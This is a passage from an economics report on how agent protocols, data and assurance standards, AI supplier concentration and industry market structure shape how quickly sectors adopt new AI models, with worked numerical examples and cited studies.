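Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to tools and data. The owner of a system, such as a customer database, writes a small program called an MCP server. An AI application gets a list of available actions from the server and passes their descriptions to the model. The model chooses an action, such as "find this customer's orders", and the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. Any AI application that supports MCP can use the same server, so the server counts as one of the 45 adapters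 in the opening example.

Anthropic stopped governing MCP alone in December 2025, when it contributed the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. The new foundation's *AAIF Turns One* reports 310 member organisations in December 2026, up from 49 at launch. The foundation also hosts Open Responses, a common request format based on a newer OpenAI interface.

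Anthropic gave away a successful standard, although Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility. It probably gains more from the connections that an open protocol brings than it would from keeping MCP to itself. A model is more useful when it can reach more business systems, and the owners of those systems are more likely to write an MCP server if it works with every supplier's models.

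The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that its new members included Royal Bank of Canada and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most of the other companies that joined that quarter sell software, cloud services or security. This is natural for a young technical standard, but it gives software companies more influence over MCP than the builders and nursing homes that might eventually depend on it.

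MCP is popular with developers. In the foundation's 2026 survey of its members, 89% of respondents were using or evaluating MCP. But these organisations had joined a foundation that promotes such standards, and the figure combines those that rely on MCP with those only considering it.

The foundation also reports more than 5 billion downloads of MCP's software development kits, 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Download counts are poor evidence of adoption because a company's build system may download a package again each time a programmer changes the code. At 50 changes a day, that would produce 18,250 downloads a year with no new users. The foundation counts about 250,000 developers who engaged with any of its projects. If they were the only users, each would account for about 18,000 downloads in the past year on average.

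Standards can also need upgrading. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the 28 July 2026 version as a break with earlier ones, especially for large deployments that run on several servers. Among other changes, the new version removes the opening exchange that sets up a session between the application and the server. This should make big systems easier to run, but firms that connected their data early now have to update their connectors. Farrell and Saloner's early adopters faced a similar penalty.

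### Agents that talk and agents that pay

MCP connects a model to a tool, such as a stock database. Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025, lets one AI agent find another and give it work. A manufacturer's purchasing agent could use it to request a quote from a supplier's agent. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it can do. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

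Agent2Agent seems to be much less widely used than MCP. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it. A firm can benefit from an MCP server that connects its own model to its own data, but the value of Agent2Agent depends on other companies also having agents to talk to. The bar code also depended on adoption by other companies, and it took about a decade to overcome that problem.

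Early users of Agent2Agent also had to change their software. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong in its details. In one example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the message for a task in progress changed from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING", which an older program won't recognise. During such a transition, two firms can both support Agent2Agent and still have software that can't work together.

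Payments by AI agents have no single leading standard. 황 (2026), a security executive at a South Korean technology company, groups the main protocols by function in the column *에이전트가 결제하는 시대, 승부는 표준에서 갈린다*.

| Protocol | Backers or governing body | Job |
|---|---|---|
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | Ordering and checkout |
| UCP | Google, with Shopify | Ordering and checkout |
| AP2 | Google, now the FIDO Alliance | Proving that a customer authorised the agent to pay |
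| MPP | Stripe and Tempo | Moving the money |
| x402 | Coinbase, now a foundation under the Linux Foundation | Moving the money |

Some of these protocols complement each other. UCP relies on AP2 for authorisation, and AP2 has an extension for x402. The direct rivals are ACP and UCP at the checkout, and MPP and x402 in moving money. Google and Stripe each back two protocols and belong to the x402 foundation, so they are likely to keep a place in the market whichever protocols win.

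New protocols keep appearing. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra lead the Personal Agent Protocol, according to クラウド Watch's *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか* (2026). The protocol addresses whether, and how far, a customer has allowed an agent to act on an account. A rival, PACT, appeared on the same day. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison on poppy.md, a site about the Personal Agent Protocol, predicts that some of these standards will merge or fade.

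The total value of agent payments is still tiny. In the 30 days before its foundation launched in July 2026, x402 handled about 75 million payments worth $24 million, an average of 32 cents each. That is about $800,000 a day worldwide. South Korea's online payment gateways alone handled about 1.55 trillion won (more than $1 billion) a day in 2025.

A shop that waits for one of these protocols to win is in the same position as the clinic, and if enough shops wait, none of the protocols will spread. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns that waiting may be merchants' biggest mistake, because there probably won't be a single winner. Large retailers can afford to support several protocols at once, while small shops will more likely wait for their payment company to add support.

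Even a single protocol wouldn't remove the legal obstacles. As 황 explains, South Korean law restricts when customers can hand their means of payment to a third party, which could include an AI agent. In June 2026 the country's financial regulator chose to start with controlled trials rather than allow agents to pay freely.

### Have these protocols sped anything up?

No published study appears to measure whether MCP or any of these agent protocols made firms adopt AI sooner or helped a sector gain from an upgrade faster. The connector arithmetic gives a good reason to expect some effect, but it doesn't show how large. Use of AI and use of MCP have grown over the same period, and causation could run either way, since firms that use more AI have more reason to want connectors.

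Basker and Simcoe's work suggests a better test. Makers of business software released their MCP servers at different times. If two accounting packages had similar customers but one got its server a year earlier, researchers could compare how soon each group of customers began using AI on their accounts, and how long each group took to start using the next new model. To measure the effect on how much lags differ between sectors, they would need to make the same comparison in slow sectors as well as fast ones.

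These standards may matter less than older ones did, because AI has become good at writing connectors and adapters. If each one costs $20,000 in programmers' time, the 200 connectors would cost $4 million and the 45 adapters $900,000, so a shared standard would save $3.1 million. If AI cuts the cost of each to $1,000, the saving falls to $155,000. Some agents can also work through the same screens that people use, without a connector.

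Shared standards may still reduce the work of security review. A security team has to review each connector that can reach sensitive data, and reviewing 45 connectors is less work than reviewing 200, whoever wrote them. However, a fault in a shared component can affect everyone who uses it. Firms with strict security rules would benefit most from the lighter review load, so shared standards could bring slow sectors a little closer to fast ones.

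### Common data formats

MCP defines how a model requests data but not what the data look like. Two hospitals could both have MCP servers, but one might return a patient's medicines as a tidy list and the other as a scanned page. A model can read both, but somebody has to check that it reads the scan correctly.

US health care has gone further than most sectors in agreeing on data formats. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard from the health-data organisation HL7, defines common formats for data such as patient details, prescriptions and test results. Federal rules required makers of certified health-records software to provide a FHIR interface by the end of 2022. An AI tool that checks for dangerous drug combinations can therefore request a patient's medication list in much the same way from any certified system.

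Even with the FHIR standard, an upgrade takes plenty of work. Hospitals may use different local codes for the same blood test. Writing to a record is often harder than reading from it, so a tool that drafts notes may need a separate arrangement with the records vendor. FHIR also doesn't shorten the months that a hospital spends on approval and redesigning its work.

Construction has a standard format for digital building models, called IFC, but much of a contractor's daily information is in drawings, schedules, emails, photographs and site diaries. A company selling an AI scheduling tool to 50 contractors may have to learn 50 ways of recording a delay. A better model can help, because it can read messy documents that older software couldn't. Contractors might then gain more from an improvement in the model than hospitals whose data are already in order would.

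Health care uses more AI than the average US sector, but this is weak evidence that FHIR speeds up adoption, because much of that use may be in writing notes or answering emails, which need little structured data. Differences within health care are more suggestive. Nursing homes use AI much less than doctors' offices do, and fewer of them probably have a FHIR interface, because they were left out of the federal programme that paid hospitals and doctors to install certified electronic records. But nursing homes also have less money, and more of their work is physical, which could explain the gap in AI use without FHIR.

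### Standards for trust

The standards discussed so far are compatibility standards, which determine whether products work together. Assurance standards set out what an organisation or product must do before others should trust it. A tool can meet every compatibility standard and still sit unused while a hospital decides whether it's safe.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international assurance standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and monitor them in use. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation follows it. The certificate can spare customers some of the questions they would otherwise ask, but it doesn't show that a particular model gives accurate answers.

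The European Union's AI Act gives assurance standards legal weight. It imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If a company follows an officially recognised European standard, called a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but then it has to show for itself that its system meets those requirements.

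A shared standard can speed up adoption or slow it down. Suppose three sectors would take 4, 10 and 24 months to review an upgrade themselves. A common certificate would take 9 months to obtain, and each sector would then need one more month for its own checks.

| Hypothetical case | Sector A | Sector B | Sector C | Average wait | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 4 | 10 | 24 | 12.7 | 20 |
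| Optional certificate | 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Compulsory certificate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Compulsory certificate, one year late | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

*All figures are in months, invented for illustration, and cover only the review.*

The optional certificate gives the shortest average wait, because the quick sector doesn't have to slow down. With the compulsory one, all three sectors upgrade together, but the average wait is two months longer. If the compulsory certificate is late, the sectors still upgrade together, but the average wait is longer than with no certificate. The comparison leaves out the harm that a hasty review might miss, and preventing that harm is the main argument for making a certificate compulsory.

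Such delays are realistic. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver standards for the AI Act in 2025 but fell behind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Postponing the rules lets companies keep selling, but a cautious hospital or bank may still wait until it knows what the standards will require.

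When upgrades are frequent, it matters what a certificate covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so it can remain valid when the organisation changes models, whereas a product assessment may not. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment, much as the FDA's change control plans do for medical devices.

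## Does concentration among AI suppliers speed up shared upgrades or slow them down?

A cartel got the Southern railways to change gauge in two days, and the railways then kept most of the benefit. A dominant AI supplier could have similarly mixed effects. It can give every customer an upgrade on the same day and can afford to help lagging sectors use it, but it can also charge more, release upgrades later or keep its best model to itself.

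### Why suppliers and users invest too little

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, the economists behind the standard definition of a general purpose technology, modelled how its supplier and its users depend on each other. In their model, a single supplier chooses the technology's quality, z, and its price, w. Each sector chooses how far to develop its own technology, T, such as contract-checking software that runs on a language model. A sector picks the T that maximises:

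π(w, z, T) − C(T)

Here π is what the sector earns before paying for its own research, and C is the cost of that research. The sector earns more when z is higher and less when w is higher. A higher z also makes each extra dollar of the sector's research more valuable, so sectors invest more when the model is better. Sectors with better applications buy more from the supplier, which gives the supplier a reason to improve the model again.

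Even so, both sides invest less than would be best for them together. Each pays the full cost of its own improvements but shares the benefit with the other, since sectors gain from a better model and the supplier sells more when sectors build better applications. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this the vertical externality. There is also a horizontal externality between sectors. If insurers build better AI tools and buy more from the supplier, the supplier has more reason to improve the model, and hospitals benefit too. But insurers have no reason to count that benefit when they set their research budgets.

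Suppose an AI supplier improves its model by z, at a cost of z², and a legal-software company improves its product by T, at a cost of T². Together the improvements are worth 4z + 4T + zT, which the companies share equally. The zT term makes each improvement more valuable when the other is larger. If each company considers only its own half of the value and its own cost, both choose an improvement of about 1.3. If they planned together, both would choose 4. Without the zT term, they would choose 1 separately and 2 together. The term therefore increases the shortfall from joint planning from a half to two thirds.

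Changing the price doesn't solve the problem. If the supplier charged only what each unit costs to provide, sectors would have the right incentive to invest, but the supplier would earn nothing to pay for research. If the supplier could charge every sector the full value of the technology, the supplier would have the right incentive, but sectors would earn nothing from their own inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg therefore say that monopoly pricing is "not the villain". Both sides innovate "too little, too late" because they deal at arm's length, buying and selling without making joint plans.

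The delay comes from a second version of the model, in which the supplier and the sectors take turns innovating. Each side invests more at every step if it can forecast what the other will do. In the early 1990s, for example, makers of personal computers knew roughly when Intel's next processor was due and how powerful it would be, so they could do part of the design work before they had the chip. Suppose a legal-software company needs ten months to adapt its product to a new AI model. Its customers wait ten months after the model's release if the company can't start until then, but only four if the supplier tells it enough to do 60% of the work beforehand.

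### What a dominant supplier takes into account

A supplier with most of the market has more reason than a smaller one to make investments that benefit all suppliers. Suppose a training programme for building firms would cost $10 million and raise AI suppliers' combined profits by $30 million, divided according to market share. A supplier with 80% of the market would gain $24 million, so it would pay for the programme. A supplier with 20% would gain only $6 million, so it wouldn't.

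IBM in computing and AT&T in telecommunications once played this leading role. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that both could encourage other companies to develop complementary products. After competition spread technical progress across many firms, alliances, consortia and standards bodies took over some of this work, but the two economists doubted that such groups could solve most of the problem.

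Suppliers without a monopoly also make such investments when they can keep enough of the benefit. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help customers build AI systems. Much of their work will presumably use Anthropic's models, so rivals would gain little from it.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model assumes a single supplier, so it can't show whether one supplier is better than four. It also leaves out how rivalry might push suppliers to innovate.

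### A markup on top of a markup

Suppose demand for an AI-based service is P = 1 − Q, where P is the price and Q the quantity, and there are no costs. A monopolist that owns both the model and the service earns Q × (1 − Q), which is highest when it sells 0.5 units at a price of 0.5.

Now suppose one monopoly owns the model and another sells the service. If the model's owner charges w per unit, the service company earns Q × (1 − Q − w), so it sells (1 − w)/2. The model's owner then earns w × (1 − w)/2, which is greatest when w is 0.5. The service company therefore sells only 0.25.

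| Model supplier | Service industry | Final price | Quantity sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Competitive | 0 | 1 |
| Monopoly | Competitive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One monopoly owns both | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Monopoly | Separate monopoly | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Each separate monopoly adds its own markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. Even the companies end up worse off, earning a combined profit of about 0.19 instead of 0.25. They could avoid this if the model's owner charged a fixed fee and nothing per unit. Subscriptions work a little like this, because an extra question costs nothing until the user reaches a limit. API customers usually pay for each token, a short piece of text, so a markup discourages every additional use.

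High prices matter most in sectors where AI is barely worthwhile. In the earlier example with four sectors, customer support adopted AI only after the supplier halved its price, while software would have adopted it without the price cut. A dominant supplier could therefore release an upgrade to everyone at once and still delay adoption in some sectors by charging too much.

### One supplier or four?

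Suppose four suppliers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all customers. The largest releases an upgrade now, and the others match it after 2, 4 and 6 months. If no customers change supplier, their average wait is:

0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 2 months

A single supplier would deliver an upgrade to all customers at once. But if the lack of rivals delayed the release by more than two months, customers would wait longer on average than they would with four suppliers.

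The single supplier's advantage is smaller if customers can switch. If half the customers of the slower suppliers moved to the leader on release day, the average wait with four suppliers would fall to one month. A one-month delay would then be enough to erase the single supplier's advantage.

Staggered releases don't necessarily widen the gap between sectors. If every sector used the four suppliers in the same proportions, each would wait two months on average. The gap would grow only if the proportions differed, for example if law firms mostly used the slowest supplier. Two months is also short compared with the time approval and reorganisation can take.

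Some evidence suggests that rivalry brings upgrades sooner. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked which model scored highest on a combined index of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. From around April 2024, when Anthropic and Google began to take the lead, the top model changed much more often. But many of the later improvements were smaller, and spending on AI was also growing fast, so we can't attribute the whole change to rivalry.

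### How an upgrade reaches customers

In a chatbot app, the supplier can replace the model and most users get the new one without doing anything. Companies that use an API can often either request a model by a general name, which the supplier redirects to newer versions, or pin their software to a dated version that stays the same. Pinning gives companies time to test an upgrade and protects them from a faulty one, but they get no improvement until somebody changes the setting.

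A firm can pin an old version only as long as the supplier keeps it running. Suppliers eventually retire old models, partly to free computing capacity, and a dominant supplier's retirement dates set the upgrade deadline for most of the market. Suppose a software firm plans to upgrade on release day, a bank after 6 months and an insurer after 20. If the supplier retires the old model after 12 months, the insurer has to move eight months earlier, and the time between the first and last firm to upgrade falls from 20 months to 12. If the insurer can't finish its tests by then, it may have to switch its tool off.

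Customers sometimes resist upgrades. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users attached to its personality protested, according to Narayanan and Kapur in *Up the Stack*.

Cloud companies also resell models, which makes them easier to get. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a company that already keeps its data with Amazon may be able to use Claude without a full security review of a new supplier. Google's Gemini models are available only through Google. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models, whose developers control who can run them, cost nearly the same from every reseller, so resale does not make them much cheaper.

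The cloud market is itself concentrated. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) puts the three largest providers' share at 74% in 2023. Competing AI suppliers may therefore reach customers through the same few clouds.

### How quickly do customers change models?

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied three releases there in early 2025. Use of each new model jumped, then levelled off within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rival models lost little. Use of the other two, both Google models, grew without an obvious fall in the use of any rival.

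These customers upgraded quickly, but few seem to have switched suppliers. That is a problem for customers of the slower suppliers in the example above, because only switching would shorten their wait.

The later study by Demirer and colleagues covers more releases and finds that the most popular models change quickly. The ten most-used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use on OpenRouter, and none of them had existed in February. In late August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 also took a substantial share from Google and Anthropic, although use of other models didn't immediately fall.

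Users in programming and law adopted new versions quickly, while those in trivia and marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of their most popular model. The models used for programming averaged 0.51 on the index of benchmarks and those used for translation averaged 0.32, compared with above 0.7 for the best model. Translators may be slow to upgrade because an older, cheaper model already does what they need.

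It is less clear how many businesses use several suppliers. Fradkin found that popular coding and chat apps each used a mixture of models, but this may be because different users of the same app chose different ones. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Microsoft Azure's business customers using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, though most of these firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI at the time, so a firm that used two models often had only one supplier.

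OpenRouter probably makes switching look easier than it is for most businesses. It is designed to make models interchangeable, many of its customers are young software companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of its recent use. It is also a small part of the market. Azure's AI service handled about as many tokens in one quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did in most of the year. A hospital that has connected its records to one supplier's model can't switch as easily as an app developer on OpenRouter.

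### How concentrated is the supply of AI?

No public source gives reliable shares for the whole market, but several measure parts of it. Peterson collected the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for language model use, drawing partly on OpenRouter data. The OECD counted the developers whose models offered the best quality available at their price.

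| Source | Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson | Annual pace of revenue, spring 2026 | OpenAI about $24 billion, Anthropic over $47 billion | Different months and perhaps different accounting |
| Demirer and colleagues | Share of tokens on OpenRouter, 2025 | Largest supplier 25–50%, second 15–30% | Leaves out ChatGPT and most direct sales |
| Du | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years | Relies partly on OpenRouter |
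| OECD | Developers with the best quality for the price | Rose from 2 to 8 in three years | Counts developers, not sales |

The revenue figures don't show that Anthropic has twice OpenAI's share. OpenAI's figure is from March and Anthropic's is from May, and the two may count sales through cloud companies differently. If a cloud company sold $10 billion of access to a model and kept $2 billion, the model's developer could report either $10 billion or $8 billion in revenue. The comparison also leaves out Google.

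Du's index fell to 2,086, from the level of a market with about 2.2 equal suppliers to that of one with about 4.8. It is still above 1,800, the level at which the US Department of Justice considers a market highly concentrated.

AI supply is more concentrated within individual uses than across the market as a whole. Demirer and colleagues calculated the index for each use on OpenRouter and found values between 3,000 and 5,000 for many of them, including programming, health and marketing. Translation came close to 8,000, roughly the level of a market split 89% to 11% between two suppliers. One supplier's release schedule can therefore determine when most users in a domain get a better model, even when the wider market has several strong competitors.

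### Will concentration last?

Some scholars argue that AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Training a model is expensive, but using it to answer one more question is cheap. If training costs $1 billion, two companies that train equivalent models spend $2 billion on what one could have done for $1 billion. The leader may also learn from its users' data, build a better model and attract still more users.

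The OECD cites the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, among others, for the view that such feedback can strengthen an early lead. It adds that the largest technology companies often own several stages of the supply chain, including the cloud services that their rivals need. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues that concentration follows from how researchers improve AI. They rely on ever more computing power and data, so companies that already have both can keep pulling ahead. Anthropic alone has infrastructure commitments of at least $518 billion over about a decade, according to a Reuters report that Peterson cites.

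In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Minnesota Law Review, 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue the opposite. They accept that only about four companies compete to have the best model, but say that other developers offer similar models about six months later at far lower cost. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, excluding the cost of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years.

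They also doubt that user data will protect the leading suppliers. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which depends more on well-designed problems with checkable answers than on records of what users typed. Because customers like different things about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, several suppliers could survive even if one were better on average.

Goldstein and Salib argue convincingly that the leading AI developers have close competitors, but they understate the cost of staying in the lead. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of over $13 billion. A leading developer also has to pay for research, failed experiments and computing capacity. Peterson reports that Anthropic's operating losses in 2025 exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly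 to investment in research and growth, but those investments are part of the cost of competing if a company has to keep making them to have one of the best models.

How much a six-month delay matters depends on the work. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. A translator may not notice the difference, but an engineering firm that wants an agent to finish a day's work without help probably would. Many suppliers could therefore still compete for translation work while only a few can serve engineering firms.

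### Open-weight models and falling prices

DeepSeek's V3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. Many companies can therefore sell access to it and compete on price. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because of open-weight models.

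Even so, closed models kept most of the market. Open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. According to the paper's introduction, the share stayed below 30%, which conflicts with these figures. Customers who pay ten times as much for similar benchmark scores presumably value something the benchmarks don't measure, or don't trust the cheaper models.

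Open-weight models also limit a supplier's control over upgrades, because the supplier can't retire a copy that a hospital runs itself. The hospital can keep using a tool it has already tested, but it could also fall years behind.

AI prices have fallen steeply, though estimates vary with the method. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for GPT-4-level ability fell about a thousandfold in two years. The larger figure is for a fixed, older level of ability, so it is most relevant to sectors that don't need the newest model.

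Average spending per token on OpenRouter changed little in 2025, because customers moved to better models instead of saving money. The OECD also notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so a task can cost more even as the price per token falls.

Competition probably explains part of the fall in prices. Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024 and interprets it as the point when competition replaced technical progress as the main cause. The break alone doesn't establish why the trend changed, and cheaper chips and more efficient software could also have contributed.

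### Lock-in

Narayanan and Kapur think both critics and boosters of the AI business focus too much on companies' current profits and losses. They expect leading models to remain similar and easy to replace, and competition to push prices towards the cost of running them. Suppliers will therefore try to profit from products that customers find harder to leave.

An assistant that a company has used for two years may hold the company's documents, past conversations and custom instructions, and staff will have built their routines around it. A rival model could be just as good and still lack all of this. Long contracts, advance payments and bundling also discourage switching. If a business already pays for Microsoft's office software and Copilot seems to come free with it, a separate assistant is hard to justify.

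Switching costs determine whether customers wait for their own supplier to catch up. Suppose a rival's upgrade would be worth $20,000 a month to a firm, and the firm's current supplier will match it in four months. Switching now would bring in $80,000, so the firm should switch if that costs $50,000 but wait if it costs $120,000. When switching costs are high, the average wait in the four-supplier example moves back towards two months.

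Lock-in could still speed up later upgrades from the same supplier. A firm whose records and workflows are already connected to Claude can try the next Claude model almost at once. But if the supplier falls behind or raises its prices, the firm can't easily leave. Open standards and a right to export stored data would make leaving easier, although staff would still have to learn a new product.

### When suppliers hold an upgrade back

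The discussion so far assumes that suppliers want to sell their best models to everyone. In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to a selected group of companies because of cybersecurity risks. Selective access lets the supplier choose which domains gain first, and the OECD warns that it can favour large incumbents in cloud services, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. There may still be good reasons for it, since a model that finds software flaws could help attackers, and early access gives defenders time to fix those flaws.

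Limited computing capacity can have a similar effect. Suppose a supplier can provide 100 units of computing a day. Software firms will pay $10 each for 60 units, banks will pay $8 each for 40, and schools will pay $2 each for 50. The supplier earns most by serving the software firms and banks, so schools get nothing until capacity grows. Four suppliers with the same total capacity would probably serve the same customers first, so the cause is scarcity rather than concentration. But a dominant supplier has more freedom to depart from that order and could reserve capacity for schools or for a business partner. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to be temporary as companies build more data centres and models become more efficient.

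Suppliers may also favour domains where they own part of the business. Peterson estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic would each need well over $1 trillion in annual revenue within ten years to justify their valuations. Under much more generous assumptions, OpenAI would need $347 billion and Anthropic $386 billion. Selling access to models might not bring in that much, so both companies have reason to look for other income, such as royalties on drugs or stakes in companies that use AI. A supplier with a share in a drug company's profits would have a reason to give that company a new model before the drug company's competitors get it.

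At the extreme, a supplier could withhold its best model entirely and use it only for its own research. AI development would then benefit from the model, while every other domain would have to wait.

Such a wait before release wouldn't appear in the average lag or the spread of lags, because both are measured from the day of release. Sectors could seem to be catching up with the newest public model while falling further behind the models suppliers use themselves.

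Competition limits how long one company can withhold an ability, since a rival may release something similar. If Goldstein and Salib are right about the six-month gap, the delay might be fairly short. But that gap describes how quickly followers have matched models that were already public. Some developers train their models to imitate the answers of stronger ones, which they can't do with a model they can't access. If a company withholds a model for safety reasons, its rivals may do the same. With only about four companies at the frontier, a few such decisions could delay an upgrade for every sector.

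## Do concentrated industries and their software vendors adopt sooner?

Engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, in 1949. A few large companies dominated the US steel industry, and the first major producer to adopt the furnace did so in 1964, according to *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002). The furnace accounted for 12.2% of US capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980. Weak competition may explain the delay, but the furnace was also still improving, which would give a firm in any market a reason to wait.

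There are good arguments that concentration among the users of a technology speeds up adoption. Suppose an AI system costs $1 million a year to run and saves 2% of a firm's costs. A firm with annual costs of $200 million would save $4 million, so it would adopt the system. If ten firms with costs of $20 million each shared the same market, each would save only $400,000, so none would adopt it. A firm with few rivals can also keep more of the benefit of what it learns, because fewer firms can copy it.

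Concentration can also slow adoption, because a firm without rivals loses no customers by waiting. Such a firm also earns more on each order, so it loses more if the changeover disrupts its work. If a firm fails to deliver 1,000 orders while its staff learn a new system, it loses $50,000 if it makes $50 per order, but only $5,000 if competition has pushed its profit down to $5 per order.

Akhavein, Frame and White (2001), in *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations*, trace the first view to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that large firms with market power could raise capital and absorb risk more easily. They also cite a literature review that found any link between concentration and innovation to be "fragile".

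### Why identical firms adopt at different times

Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* showed that two identical firms may adopt at different dates even if both know exactly what the technology is worth. Say each firm earns $100,000 a year before either adopts. A firm that adopts alone earns $160,000, partly by taking customers from the other, whose profit falls to $80,000. If both adopt, each earns $120,000. Adoption costs $640,000 in year 0, falling each year to $490,000, $370,000, $275,000, $200,000, $145,000 and finally $100,000 in year 6, where it stays. The example ignores interest.

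The first firm to adopt gains $60,000 a year, so it waits while the cost is falling by more than that each year, and adopts in year 4. The second gains only $40,000 a year, because its rival already has the technology, so it waits until year 6, a two-year gap that comes purely from strategy. Reinganum (1981), in *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology*, found the same pattern with many firms, as long as each adoption makes the technology less valuable to the next firm. Some firms in a sector would therefore lag behind others even if they all had the same staff, data and customers.

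In Reinganum's model, firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) instead lets each firm watch the other and change its plans. The table shows what the two firms in the example earn if the second still adopts in year 6.

| First firm adopts in | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
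| Year 4 | 520 | 460 |
| Year 3 | 505 | 440 |
| Year 2 | 470 | 420 |
| Year 1 | 410 | 400 |
| Year 0 | 320 | 380 |

*Thousands of dollars, added up to year 6, after the cost of adoption.*

If one firm plans to adopt in year 4, the other does better by adopting slightly earlier, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still. The planned date keeps moving earlier until about year 1, when being first is hardly better than being second. The firms have then competed away most of the advantage, and each earns about $400,000.

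The threat of being overtaken leads the first firm to adopt three years earlier, but the second firm still waits until year 6. The average adoption date therefore moves from year 5 to year 3.5, while the gap between the firms grows from two years to five.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that when two firms compete and the gain from moving first is small, late adoption by both can be stable. If a lone adopter earned only $140,000 a year, for example, a firm could make at most $495,000 by moving first. Each would make $500,000 if both waited until year 6, so neither would have a reason to adopt earlier.

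Uncertainty also affects when firms adopt. In Hoppe's own model, the first firm to adopt reveals to its rival whether the technology works. The firms race to adopt if success is likely, but if it is doubtful enough, each prefers to let the other take the risk. Two hospitals might therefore hurry to adopt an AI billing tool that they expect to work, while each waits for the other to try an AI diagnostic tool that they doubt.

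The evidence that firms race their rivals to adopt new technology is mixed. Hoppe describes research on US daily newspapers adopting offset printing presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press, as one would expect if a rival creates pressure. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found that firm size affected adoption, and found little sign that firms were responding to each other's adoption.

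### Cash machines

Banking is a better test than most industries because banks in different towns face very different amounts of competition while choosing whether to adopt the same machine. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, used this variation to study automatic teller machines in the United States. They estimated how likely a bank that hadn't yet adopted was to do so at each point in time. Larger banks were more likely to adopt, and so were banks in more concentrated local markets, even after controlling for size and other differences.

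This is decent evidence that concentration sped up adoption, but the effect may have been temporary. *Behind the Diffusion Curve*, another analysis of cash machines, found that concentration made a bank more likely to adopt them only while few banks in its market had them. Banks were also more likely to adopt cash machines when more of their local rivals already had them. So concentration may have helped bring the first cash machines to a town but done little to get the last few banks to adopt them.

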